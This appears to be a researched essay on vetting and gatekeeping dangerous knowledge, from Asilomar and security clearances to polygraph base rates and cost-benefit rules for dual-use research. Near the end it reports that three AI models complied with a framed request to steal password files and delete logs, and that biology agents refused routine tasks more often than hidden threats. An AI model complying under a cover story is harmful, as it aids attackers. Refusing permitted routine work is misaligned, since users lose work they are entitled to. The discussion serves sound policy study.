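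In February 1975, 150 scientists met for three days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They voted to replace the moratorium with a complicated scheme of containment rules and to put off certain experiments. Fredrickson thought the rules were perverse because they restricted the experiments that could have shown how large the risks were. The advisory committee first met immediately after the conference and spent a year drafting guidelines, which were published in July 1976 after a public review.

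Scientists had raised the alarm, attended the meeting and filled most of the committee's seats. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who later served three terms on the committee, concedes in his foreword to the memoir that one can fault Asilomar for being semi-private and inviting a narrow group. Some critics were themselves researchers. In a statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), some of them accused nobody of bad intentions but said "we can hardly trust ourselves to be altruistic" about their own work. They wanted people other than animal virologists and molecular biologists involved.

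Commercial interest in the research strengthened the objection. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, a critique from the time, reported that Wall Street was inviting molecular biologists to give briefings. General Electric already held three patents, and Stanford and the University of California had applied for their own. Towns that expected to host the research joined the debate, and members of Congress considered creating a new regulator.

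In late 1978 NIH enlarged the committee and added several non-scientists. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to orders from Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, while Walters calls it "gentle prodding". Berg and several other scientists protested that laypeople would not understand the issues. One of the new members, the former congressman Ray Thornton, later chaired the committee.

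Congress did not create a regulator, and the enlarged committee remained the central overseer from 1979. After some delays, the committee and NIH rapidly relaxed the rules in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 they had handed most of what remained to local institutions. Maxine Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, had complained by the start of 1979 that relaxation was too slow, but the public members had barely arrived by then. Walters puts more of the blame on the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision. He estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set the research back by two or three years at most.

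So the outcome Berg's side feared did not occur, though this is weak evidence that lay members judge science well. Reassuring data had accumulated, and other industrialised countries were relaxing their rules at about the same time, so an all-scientist committee would probably have made similar decisions. Including lay members more clearly helped the committee's legitimacy. People came to see it as representing the range of public opinion, according to Walters, and politicians left it alone. Walters is sympathetic to the committee, but the failure of the bills supports his account.

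By 1980 some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the guidelines voluntary. They had a fair point that their original question had been answered. Fredrickson and Thornton relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. A few years later it began reviewing proposals to transfer genes into human patients, and the first authorised experiment took place in 1990. Because they had kept the committee, a panel of mixed membership already existed when this new question arose, which involved patients as well as laboratories.

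A secret regime could copy the committee's membership more easily than its effect on the public. The committee met in public and published its records, so people could see what the lay members had heard. Lay members with clearances can tell the public that they were persuaded, but not what persuaded them.

### How the power to classify passes down

Governments choose the people who classify state secrets mainly by the office they hold. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, the power to first classify information belongs to the president, the vice president and officials the president designates. They can delegate it to subordinates. Agency heads must keep delegations to the minimum and make sure that each holder has a demonstrable and continuing need for the power, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The order also requires yearly training,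 which covers how to avoid overclassification. But officials are chosen because their jobs require the power, and they can meet that test without being especially good at telling dangerous information from harmless information.

The number of these original classification authorities fell by about 60% between 2001 and fiscal year 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2001 Annual Report* counted 4,132. Ten years later there were 2,362, then the lowest number on record, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). Fiscal year 2024 had 1,661 delegations, with 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential.

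That drop is a poor measure of how much the government classifies, because most classification decisions copy earlier ones. In fiscal year 2017 agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 for each original. These are still the latest government-wide figures, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026. The oversight office stopped publishing the counts because the agencies' data were too poor to use.

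An email from March 2025 illustrates the last step. About 17 hours before American air strikes began, the head of US Central Command sent senior officials details of their means and timing. His staff marked the email Secret and barred its release to foreign nationals. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that this marking followed the executive order and the command's own classification guide. Because the guide already specified how to treat such details, the staff only had to recognise them.

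The official who writes a guide therefore decides thousands of later cases at once, so an agency should choose guide writers with more care than the title suggests. Software that applies a badly written guide will repeat its errors faster than any clerk could. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *CY 2024 Annual Report to Congress* says the Energy Department has an AI tool that helps derivative classifiers find classified information in documents. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that the Defense Department introduced a system in November 2026 to manage its growing volume of classified material.

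### Signs that an appointment has gone wrong

An outsider who cannot judge a panel's decisions can still check who sits on it and who appointed them. One bad sign is that a body reviews work it also funds, as some funders of biology still do with their own grants. NIH both funded and reviewed recombinant DNA research. Walters thinks this worked reasonably well because its committee acted openly, the director let the committee work independently, and researchers knew they could lose their funding for breaking the rules.

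NIH used that power after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised recombinant DNA treatment on two patients abroad in 1980. Fredrickson appointed a group of NIH employees to investigate, and imposed penalties that affected Cline's current grants and his chances of new ones for three years. But a funder cannot impose such penalties on people it does not fund. Between 1986 and 1995, American industry's spending on health research tripled to $18.6 billion, while federal spending roughly doubled to $13.4 billion. Walters now sees good theoretical arguments for separating oversight from funding, with the overseers reporting to a cabinet secretary or an independent agency.

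Secret membership is another warning sign. Outsiders who don't know the members' names can't check their employers, qualifications or past mistakes. A government may have a real reason to hide the names, since foreign intelligence services could target people who know which results are most dangerous. In that case, it can give the names and declarations of interest to a legislative committee with clearances. Dealing with classified matters is not enough of a reason by itself. The Public Interest Declassification Board deals with them too, and its *CY2025 Report to Congress* (2026) opens with the names of all nine members.

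Membership that never changes is the hardest of these faults to notice, because a long-serving panel looks experienced. People who have decided cases together for 15 years have heard each other's arguments many times, and their errors probably overlap more than they did at the start, which reduces the advantage of having several members. Officials can also keep authority they no longer use, as with the four officials who had not classified anything in nearly 15 years.

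Replacing all of a board's members at once would waste what they have learned. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978, while running NIH, and a newcomer would have needed a long time to catch up. Staggered terms are the usual compromise. On a board of six with staggered six-year terms, one member leaves each year and the other five remember the previous year's cases.

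## Vetting the people who are given access

Members of such a board need access to the restricted material to do their work, as do the researchers whose cases they review. A government usually checks a person's background before granting access.

### How a security clearance is decided

In the United States, people cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. An employer with secret work sponsors the applicant, who fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives abroad, debts, drugs and arrests. Most people then start work before the checks are complete. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80% of all federal workers in vetting did so, based on returns from roughly half the agencies. They start on a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick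 record checks.

Investigators compare the form with police, court and credit records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of these investigations, according to GAO. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the results under the 13 headings of the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which include allegiance, foreign influence, debt, alcohol and misuse of computers. The adjudicator has to consider the whole person, including how recent the conduct is, how old the applicant was at the time, and whether someone could use it for blackmail. An old drug offence may not matter much, but lying about it on the form might. The adjudicator has to count any remaining doubt against the applicant.

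An applicant facing refusal receives a statement of reasons and can contest it, and the whole process can take more than two years. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00843*, a man applied in March 2024 and received his statement of reasons, about alcohol and psychological conditions, in August 2025. The administrative judge, Foreman (2026), ruled against him in April 2026.

Until February 2026, DCSA also held hearings for military and civilian staff it had investigated. The Pentagon's general counsel ended the practice because a 1995 executive order entitles people to appear before someone other than the investigating agency. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Legal Determination* (2026), also faulted DCSA over access to lawyers, witnesses and evidence. It voided the decisions DCSA had made after its hearings and sent the cases to a separate office, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. In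 May, a Justice Department opinion applied the same rule to intelligence agencies that investigate their own staff, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026).

The appeals office reviewed 462 initial denials of security clearances in 2021 and granted eligibility in 127, more than a quarter, according to ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022). Some of those people may simply have paid off their debts in the meantime. Courts offer much less recourse, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that deciding who may see secrets is mainly the executive's job. In May 2026 a government lawyer went further and argued that courts cannot review a president's revocation of a clearance, even one based on race or religion, according to Foretek's *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (2026).

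### How many people are cleared, waiting and refused

About 5.4 million people were eligible for access to classified information or for a sensitive post in October 2022, by GAO's count. Initial investigations for high-risk posts, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 82 days in April to June 2026, and those for moderate-risk posts took 57 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Applicants then wait for an adjudicator's decision, which takes longer than the investigation, at 126 days in Top Secret cases and 117 days in Secret ones, according to ClearanceJobs.

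These figures may be unreliable. The council's main report shows a DCSA backlog of 121,000 cases for that quarter, while its supplement shows more than 152,000. GAO checked the timeliness figures that seven agencies supplied for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86% of the figures were inaccurate.

Refusals are even harder to count, because the government has published no usable overall rate for years. The Defense Department denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019, and 3,793 in 2020, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021). Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, found 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 Defense cases in fiscal 2021, or 0.22%, though the total includes cases unrelated to clearances. In fiscal 2015 the CIA refused 8.5% of new applicants and the FBI 0.1%. The FBI drops many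 unsuitable applicants earlier and does not count them as denials, so it was not necessarily more lenient.

Debt is the most common reason for denying access in the one published breakdown, where it appeared in 378 of the 486 denials of contractors in 2017. A person in debt is easier to bribe, and debts are easy to find.

### The FBI's check for dangerous pathogens

Anyone who wants to work with anthrax, ricin or another listed pathogen or toxin goes through a much narrower check. A 2002 law forbids laboratories to give people access without government approval, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) explains. The FBI searches electronic records to see whether the person belongs to a category the law excludes, and does not make an overall judgment of the person. The excluded categories include people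 with serious convictions, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, and most nationals of countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism.

The Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. That year it granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals, each valid for up to three years, and refused 18 people. Seven were in the country illegally and six had serious convictions. Four people appealed and none succeeded. Laboratories can wait much longer than their staff. Six institutions' applications to register were still open at the end of the year, including two that had been open since 2022.

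A fixed list of exclusions lets applicants predict the result and leaves officials little room for prejudice. But someone who plans to kill will still pass if their record is clean. Partly for that reason, rules introduced in 2012 have required laboratories holding the most dangerous agents to assess their own staff, both before giving them access and afterwards. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions held such agents.

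### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Both checks mostly examine what someone has already done. The clearance guidelines state under their first heading that "there is no positive test for allegiance". The polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, is the best-known attempt at such a test. In 1999, after suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the Energy Department planned to test about 800 employees. Congress raised the number to 13,000 and then to about 20,000, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003).

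The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked out what such a programme could achieve. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. Examiners can choose how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
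|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The second setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

The cause is the low base rate *b*, the share of people screened who are spies. If a share *s* of spies and a share *f* of loyal people fail, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). In the first row, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so the chance is about 0.5%. To raise it to 50% without missing more spies, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0008, or one false alarm for every 1,250 loyal employees.

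The same arithmetic applies to tests other than the polygraph. Suppose that one of the 8,902 people approved to handle pathogens is planning an attack. A psychological test as accurate as the one in the first row would have an 80% chance of flagging that person, but it would also flag about 1,420 colleagues. AI companies have the same problem when they screen customers for rare attackers.

A second test for those who fail the first could clear most of the loyal employees. If it also caught 80% of spies, failed only 1% of loyal people and made its errors independently, about six spies and 16 loyal employees would fail both tests, few enough to investigate. The National Research Council thought combining methods was promising in theory but found no serious research on it. There was also no more accurate test to follow a failed polygraph. The council therefore advised agencies, if they used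 the polygraph at all, to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. The clearance guidelines now similarly forbid action against someone based solely on an examiner's reading of the charts.

The committee accepted that fear of the polygraph probably deters some people and prompts others to confess, even if the test is inaccurate. But both effects depend on people believing the test works, and managers who believe this may relax other precautions. The most dangerous employees also have the strongest reason to learn how to beat it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

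### Insiders who passed

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police about his politics, and the report reached MI5, the British security service. MI5 gave it little weight because it came from the Nazis. British officials needed physicists and cleared him for atomic work in 1941. When he went to America, the Manhattan Project relied on Britain's assurance. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb and confessed only in 1950, after American codebreakers had read old Soviet cables.

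The report on Fuchs was correct, but it gave MI5 weak grounds to act, because many refugees from Hitler had been on the left and few became spies. A rule excluding every refugee with a left-wing past would have kept out Fuchs, but also some of the Allies' best scientists.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large number of secret documents in 2013. A private company, USIS, had done his latest background investigation in 2011. The Justice Department later accused the firm of passing off at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete between 2008 and 2012. A better investigation might have asked more about Snowden's earlier trouble at the CIA, but it is hard to see what record would have revealed his plan. Like Fuchs, he acted mainly from conviction, which a check for debts won't detect. People disagree about whether his case was simply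 a failure, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the telephone-records programme he exposed was unlawful.

Bruce Ivins's case is harder to judge because he never stood trial. Ivins studied anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and in 2010 the FBI closed the case, naming him as the sole attacker. He had passed a polygraph in 2002, a result investigators later attributed to his use of countermeasures.

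The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence linking the spores to a flask in Ivins's charge. A National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and other people had access to the flask. Some of his colleagues still doubt his guilt. A panel of mainly psychiatric experts reviewed his medical records with a court's permission. The panel found that the records supported the FBI's case and thought his history should have kept him from getting a clearance.

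Even if the panel was right about Ivins, a general rule would be hard to write. Jones reports that the Defense Department's adjudicators took 2,361,717 actions from 2012 to 2018, of which 46,985 involved psychological issues. Only 12 of these ended in refusal or revocation on those grounds alone. Excluding everyone with such a history would have removed tens of thousands of people and discouraged others from seeing doctors.

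### Trustworthy people shut out

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war. In 1943, Army security officers knew about his communist friends and relatives and opposed clearing him, but General Leslie Groves overruled them because the project needed Oppenheimer. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the nuclear programme, cleared him again in 1947.

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance. Most of the allegations were old, but the charges also included his later advice against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, in June 1954. The only scientist on each body dissented. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see much of the file that the board had read, and the FBI had been listening to his conversations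 with them.

Officials had reached opposite decisions on largely the same history. The whole-person method allows this because adjudicators decide how much weight to give each fact, and that weight can change with politics or the government's need for the person. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, saying the commission had broken its own rules. Fuchs, a Soviet spy who had worked under Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, had no such trouble over clearance.

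Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military on missiles. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance over an allegation, which it never proved, that he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s. Unable to continue his work, he tried to go home. Officials detained him, then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 they let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile program.

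China had Soviet help in the 1950s and would presumably have built missiles without Qian. But the decision gave China, the country that was feared, one of the few people who could run a missile programme. Someone who is refused access still has the knowledge they already gained, and may no longer have a reason to stay.

### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

Suspicion of Qian and Wen Ho Lee rested partly on where they came from. Lee, who was born in Taiwan, spent nine months in solitary confinement. He then pleaded guilty in 2000 to one of the 59 charges against him, mishandling restricted data, and the judge apologised to him.

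The clearance guidelines prohibit discrimination by national origin, but they also tell adjudicators to consider an applicant's relatives and property abroad, and which country they are in. Export law goes further by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. There is some reason for this, since a government can put pressure on a researcher whose parents live under its control. But even if people from one country pose a higher risk than others, the risk that any one of them poses can still be tiny. Suppose one researcher in 100,000 steals for a foreign government, and the rate is ten times higher among those from one country. In that group, 9,999 of every 10,000 would be innocent.

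The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue theft of trade secrets and spying for China. Its clear successes included the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft-engine technology. But prosecutors also charged a series of academics, mostly for failing to disclose Chinese ties or funding rather than for passing on secrets.

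Several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021 after a jury could not agree on a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. In 2024, an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction against Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, was among those convicted, for lying about his Chinese funding and for tax offences.

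In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 known cases under the initiative, with 148 individual defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. That proportion understates the strength of the evidence, because some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. But only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no prejudice in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

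Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the damage in *Caught in the Crossfire*, a survey of about 1,300 US academics of Chinese descent. About 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. Evidence of actual departures is harder to dismiss. A Stanford summary of related work reports that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, although the pandemic and better offers from China probably explain part of the rise.

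Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 US scientists to study the effects of investigations that the National Institutes of Health began in 2018. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Vetting records seldom show work lost to over-restriction in this way. Using nationality as a proxy for risk also misses some spies. Kevin Mallory, who was convicted in 2018 of spying for China, was an American and a former CIA officer.

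Affiliation is a better guide than nationality because it reflects what a person has done. US law now requires the Defense Department to publish a list of Chinese institutions of concern, notify researchers suspected of knowingly working with them, and let those researchers appeal, according to a summary by the Association of American Universities. Researchers can't change where they were born, but they can leave a listed institution or explain a past connection with one.

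### Watching people after they get in

Vetting can confirm applicants' identity, employment and education, and show whether they have a criminal record or unpaid debts. It can also catch lies on the application form. It cannot establish what applicants will do in five years, partly because some of them have not decided yet.

The US government used to reinvestigate people with access every five or ten years. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers search records for new problems. In February 2026 it extended one part of this, an FBI service called Rap Back that reports new arrests, to more employees of private contractors (DCSA, 2026). Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new alerts worth following up per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*,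 a guide on a jobs site. DCSA's backlog of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, and ExecutiveGov reports that the agency has had trouble reaching some of the people concerned.

These systems find a new debt or arrest sooner, but they still look for the same kinds of trouble. Monitoring what people do with restricted material adds a different kind of evidence. If one in 20 employees who suddenly copy thousands of files unrelated to their jobs is leaking them, someone in that group who failed the polygraph at the first setting would have a 21% chance of being a leaker. The chance is only 0.5% in the whole workforce, where leakers are 50 times rarer.

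A regime can also limit what one person can do alone. After Snowden's leak, the NSA began requiring two people for some of the work that system administrators had done by themselves. This protects against people whose intentions change after they are given access, and it requires no judgement about anyone's character.

Pathogen laboratories keep inventories for a similar purpose. Of the 14 security matters that the Federal Select Agent Program reported to the FBI in 2024, nine were losses, and eight of those resulted from record-keeping problems. However, counting vials can miss a real theft, because a thief can take a trace of a living culture and grow more. Knowledge is even harder to guard this way. Fuchs wrote out his description of the plutonium bomb by hand, so a log of copied files would not have exposed him.

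## Deciding a case when the danger is uncertain

In 2019 a student team from Wageningen in the Netherlands entered iGEM, an international contest in which students engineer living things. Their project aimed to protect crops from bacterial infections by having insects spread a virus that attacks the bacteria. What they learned about how such viruses stick to insects might also help someone spread harmful ones. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) gave a summary of the project to eight people with experience of reviewing dual-use research. Two thought the team should at least seriously consider stopping, and the other six did not.

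### What to find out about a result

A gatekeeper should first ask what the result adds to what is already public. For the insect project, the question is how much of the method a competent biologist could already find in the literature. A paper that repeats a well-known fact adds almost no danger, but one that turns scattered facts into a working procedure may add a lot.

In computer security, researchers can measure how much a piece of information helps an attacker. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) studied proofs of concept, which are inputs or short programs that show a software flaw is real. Security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning that almost no work remained to turn it into an attack. The researchers then asked two AI models to build working attacks, with and without the proof of concept. With it, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of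 27 at level 4, and from 14 to 17 out of 24 at level 3. The other model's successes rose less at level 4, from 21 to 26, than at level 3, from 11 to 18, because it could already attack most of the level 4 flaws unaided.

How much a result adds therefore depends on who could use it. Some scientists say that nobody can predict this, so trying is pointless. Douglas replies that misuse is more likely if there is a clear way to turn a finding into a weapon and known groups want such a weapon than if neither is true. That is right, but it only allows cases to be ranked, and a gatekeeper still doesn't know whether the chance of misuse is one in a hundred or one in a million.

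The skill needed to write an answer also matters. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) rates the expertise that an AI model would supply by answering a request. An answer that any beginner could write adds little to a web search, while one that would normally take an expert with ten years' experience could help an attacker much more. It could also help a defender who has no such expert.

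The gatekeeper then has to consider the harm of withholding the result, which could prevent later treatments, products and experiments. It could also leave an exaggerated danger uncorrected, as in the botulinum case. According to the National Academies, some people think later technical information showed the mousepox paper to be less useful for misuse than it first seemed. They argue that this came to light only because a wide range of specialists could read the paper.

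Finally, the gatekeeper should ask whether a measure short of a ban would be enough. Redaction removes the details an attacker would need, and it works best when readers can understand and check the main finding without them. Often they can't. *Nature*'s editors decided in 2012 not to redact key findings as a general policy, and Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies committee that redacting key data or methods disables peer review and later research.

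Delay leaves the paper intact and gives others time to prepare. In 2012 influenza researchers agreed to pause some H5N1 experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Douglas thinks months or years could be enough to develop new rules or defences. But a delay achieves little if nobody uses the time, or if another laboratory publishes first. The gatekeeper can also share the result with selected people, as Paul Keim proposed for the toxin sequence. The Wageningen team took a much milder step than stopping when it consulted iGEM on a plan for communicating its results responsibly.

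### The break-even point

A simple rule combines these answers. Restriction is justified when the fall in the probability of misuse, multiplied by the harm misuse would cause, exceeds the benefit lost:

Δ*p* × *H* > *B*

Here Δ*p* is how much the restriction lowers the probability of misuse, *H* is the harm and *B* is the lost benefit. Suppose withholding a paper would cost society $10 million in lost benefit, and misuse would do $10 billion of harm. Withholding the paper breaks even if it lowers the probability of misuse by 10 million divided by 10 billion, or 0.1 percentage points.

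One reviewer thinks withholding the paper would lower the probability by 0.01 percentage points. This would prevent an expected $1 million of harm at a cost of $10 million, so the reviewer would publish. A second reviewer estimates a reduction of 1 percentage point, which would prevent an expected $100 million of harm, and would withhold the paper. Both have used the formula correctly, and there may be no data to show which estimate is better.

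The rule uses the fall in probability because an attacker may have other routes. If the chance of misuse is 5% with publication and 4.99% without it, the danger is serious, but withholding the paper hardly reduces it. The rule also helps reviewers see which disagreements affect the decision. If one reviewer estimates a fall of 0.01 percentage points and another estimates 0.05, they don't need to settle the difference, because both estimates are below the break-even point.

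How a panel combines its estimates can also decide the case. If nine of ten reviewers estimate 0.01 percentage points and one estimates 1, the average is 0.109, just above break-even. The panel would withhold the paper if it averaged the estimates, even though its members would vote nine to one to release it. Averaging makes sense if the one reviewer may know something the others don't, but it also lets one person's exaggerated fear block the paper.

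Milder measures can help when reviewers disagree. The following table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. The cautious reviewer thinks withholding the paper entirely would lower the probability of misuse by 0.2 percentage points. The relaxed reviewer thinks every measure is only a fifth as effective as the cautious reviewer believes.

| Measure | Benefit lost | Harm prevented, cautious estimate | Net gain | Harm prevented, relaxed estimate | Net gain |
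|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold entirely | 10 | 20 | +10 | 4 | −6 |
| Redact the method | 4 | 15 | +11 | 3 | −1 |
| Share with selected people | 3 | 17 | +14 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Delay for a year | 1 | 8 | +7 | 1.6 | +0.6 |

The reviewers disagree about whether to withhold the paper, but both think sharing it selectively or delaying it is better than publishing it at once. Greene and colleagues note that, in general, people need less agreement about the size of a risk when managing it is a small burden.

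The rule doesn't settle how much risk the public should have to bear, or whether people who would never benefit should bear it. Greene and colleagues suggest borrowing a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method that starts from a risk so low that virtually everyone would accept it. They admit that misuse of research is harder to model than a reactor accident, because it may depend on what a hostile person decides to do years later.

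### Why officials restrict too much and authors too little

The rule gives the right answer only if the person applying it weighs the harm and the lost benefit in proportion to their size. Suppose an honest official who calculates correctly would take the full blame for a disaster but feel only a tenth of the lost benefit. The official counts the $10 million benefit as $1 million, weighs it against $10 billion of harm, and so restricts once the expected fall in probability passes 0.01 percentage points. If the estimated fall is 0.05 percentage points, the official would give up $10 million of benefit to prevent an expected $5 million of harm.

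People who profit from release have the opposite bias. An author or company that would get the whole $10 million benefit but suffer only a tenth of the harm, or $1 billion, will accept restriction only if release raises the chance of harm by more than 1 percentage point. If the estimated increase is between 0.01 and 1 percentage point, the official and the author will disagree even if they accept the same estimate. More research on the danger won't settle that dispute unless it moves the estimate outside this range.

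There is little direct evidence of how strong these pressures are. The closest evidence on the official side concerns reviewers who handle requests under the US Freedom of Information Act. Baron, Sayed and Oard (2020), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, report that these reviewers consider finding every exempt passage much more important than avoiding false alarms. But this only describes office practice, and it concerns confidential policy discussions rather than national secrets. Nobody seems to have measured how much fear of blame changes decisions about classification or dual-use research.

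Evidence of the opposite bias is mixed. The National Academies cite a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors of life sciences journals, none of whom reported ever refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds. That might reflect a preference for publishing, but only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and dangerous papers may be rare. Greene and colleagues found no significant link between how risky people rated a project and how excited they were about it or how much benefit they expected from it. This is some evidence that enthusiasm doesn't make reviewers underestimate risk, although these reviewers had no career or financial stake in the projects.

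### Lists or judgement, published or secret

Rule-writers can limit such biases by telling gatekeepers in advance what to restrict. They can write a list or leave room for judgement, and they can publish the criteria or keep them secret.

| Criteria | Predictability | Ease of evasion | Room for favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | High | Easy, by working just outside the list | Little |
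| Published principles, applied case by case | Moderate | Harder, though applicants learn which arguments work | Some, but outsiders can question a decision |
| Secret list | Low | Hard at first, easier as refusals reveal the list | Considerable, because few people can check |
| Secret, open-ended judgement | Very low | Hardest to plan for | Greatest |

US policies from 2012 and 2014 show the strengths and weaknesses of a published list. They covered federally funded research that used any of 15 named agents and toxins in any of seven kinds of experiment. A researcher could tell in minutes whether a project qualified. But several speakers told the National Academies committee that the lists included harmless work on listed agents and missed dangerous work on anything else. Reviewers looking for dangerous experiments would also have missed a mathematical model, published in 2005, of an attack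 on the milk supply with botulinum toxin, because it involved no laboratory work.

Categories can also be too coarse. Linder and colleagues compare two requests to an AI model for help in making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Someone working only from a standard catalogue of attack techniques would treat them alike, because it puts both in the same category. But the Windows request is common among legitimate users and carries a low risk, while the Cisco request is unusual, needs expert skill and carries a medium risk.

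Open-ended judgement can take such differences into account, but a good cover story can sway it. Linder and colleagues asked three leading AI models to find files containing passwords in a company's online storage, download them and delete the activity logs. All three refused when the request had one preamble and complied when it had another. A human gatekeeper impressed by a university letterhead could make the same mistake. Linder and colleagues recommend judging a request by what it would accomplish and ignoring its stated purpose. That makes lying less useful, but an attacker can still split a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts, and they accept that looking at one request at a time won't catch this.

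Judging by content is also difficult. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on routine biology tasks and on tasks that concealed a threat and avoided obvious warning words. Most of the agents refused the routine tasks more often than the threats. Such screening blocks harmless work and also lets dangerous work through, so making it stricter or looser would reduce one error but increase the other.

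Linder and colleagues propose a compromise between a list and free judgement. Experts rate each request for how much of an attack it completes, the possible harm, the skill involved, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users would ask for it. A policy then turns the ratings into a decision. Linder and colleagues wrote three sample policies, and some requests pass under one but fail under the other two with the same ratings. So written criteria can make reviewers look at the same features, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

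*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers a different written scheme, for biology. It divides questions to AI models into a narrow set that models should refuse for all general users, a second set that verified researchers may ask, and a broad set that models should always answer. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 test questions, and each question needed consensus approval to be included. This produces clear examples for training and testing, but it would have excluded any question the specialists could not agree on, and a gatekeeper needs the most help with those questions.

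Published criteria show an attacker where the line is, and sometimes what a government fears most, which is the case for keeping them secret. But anyone who can submit many requests can find the line by trial and error, slowly with journal papers and quickly with an AI model. Secrecy also means that honest researchers can't plan around the rules, and an applicant who suspects favouritism can't check the decision against them. The US government's framework for AI models is unpublished, so it has these problems too.

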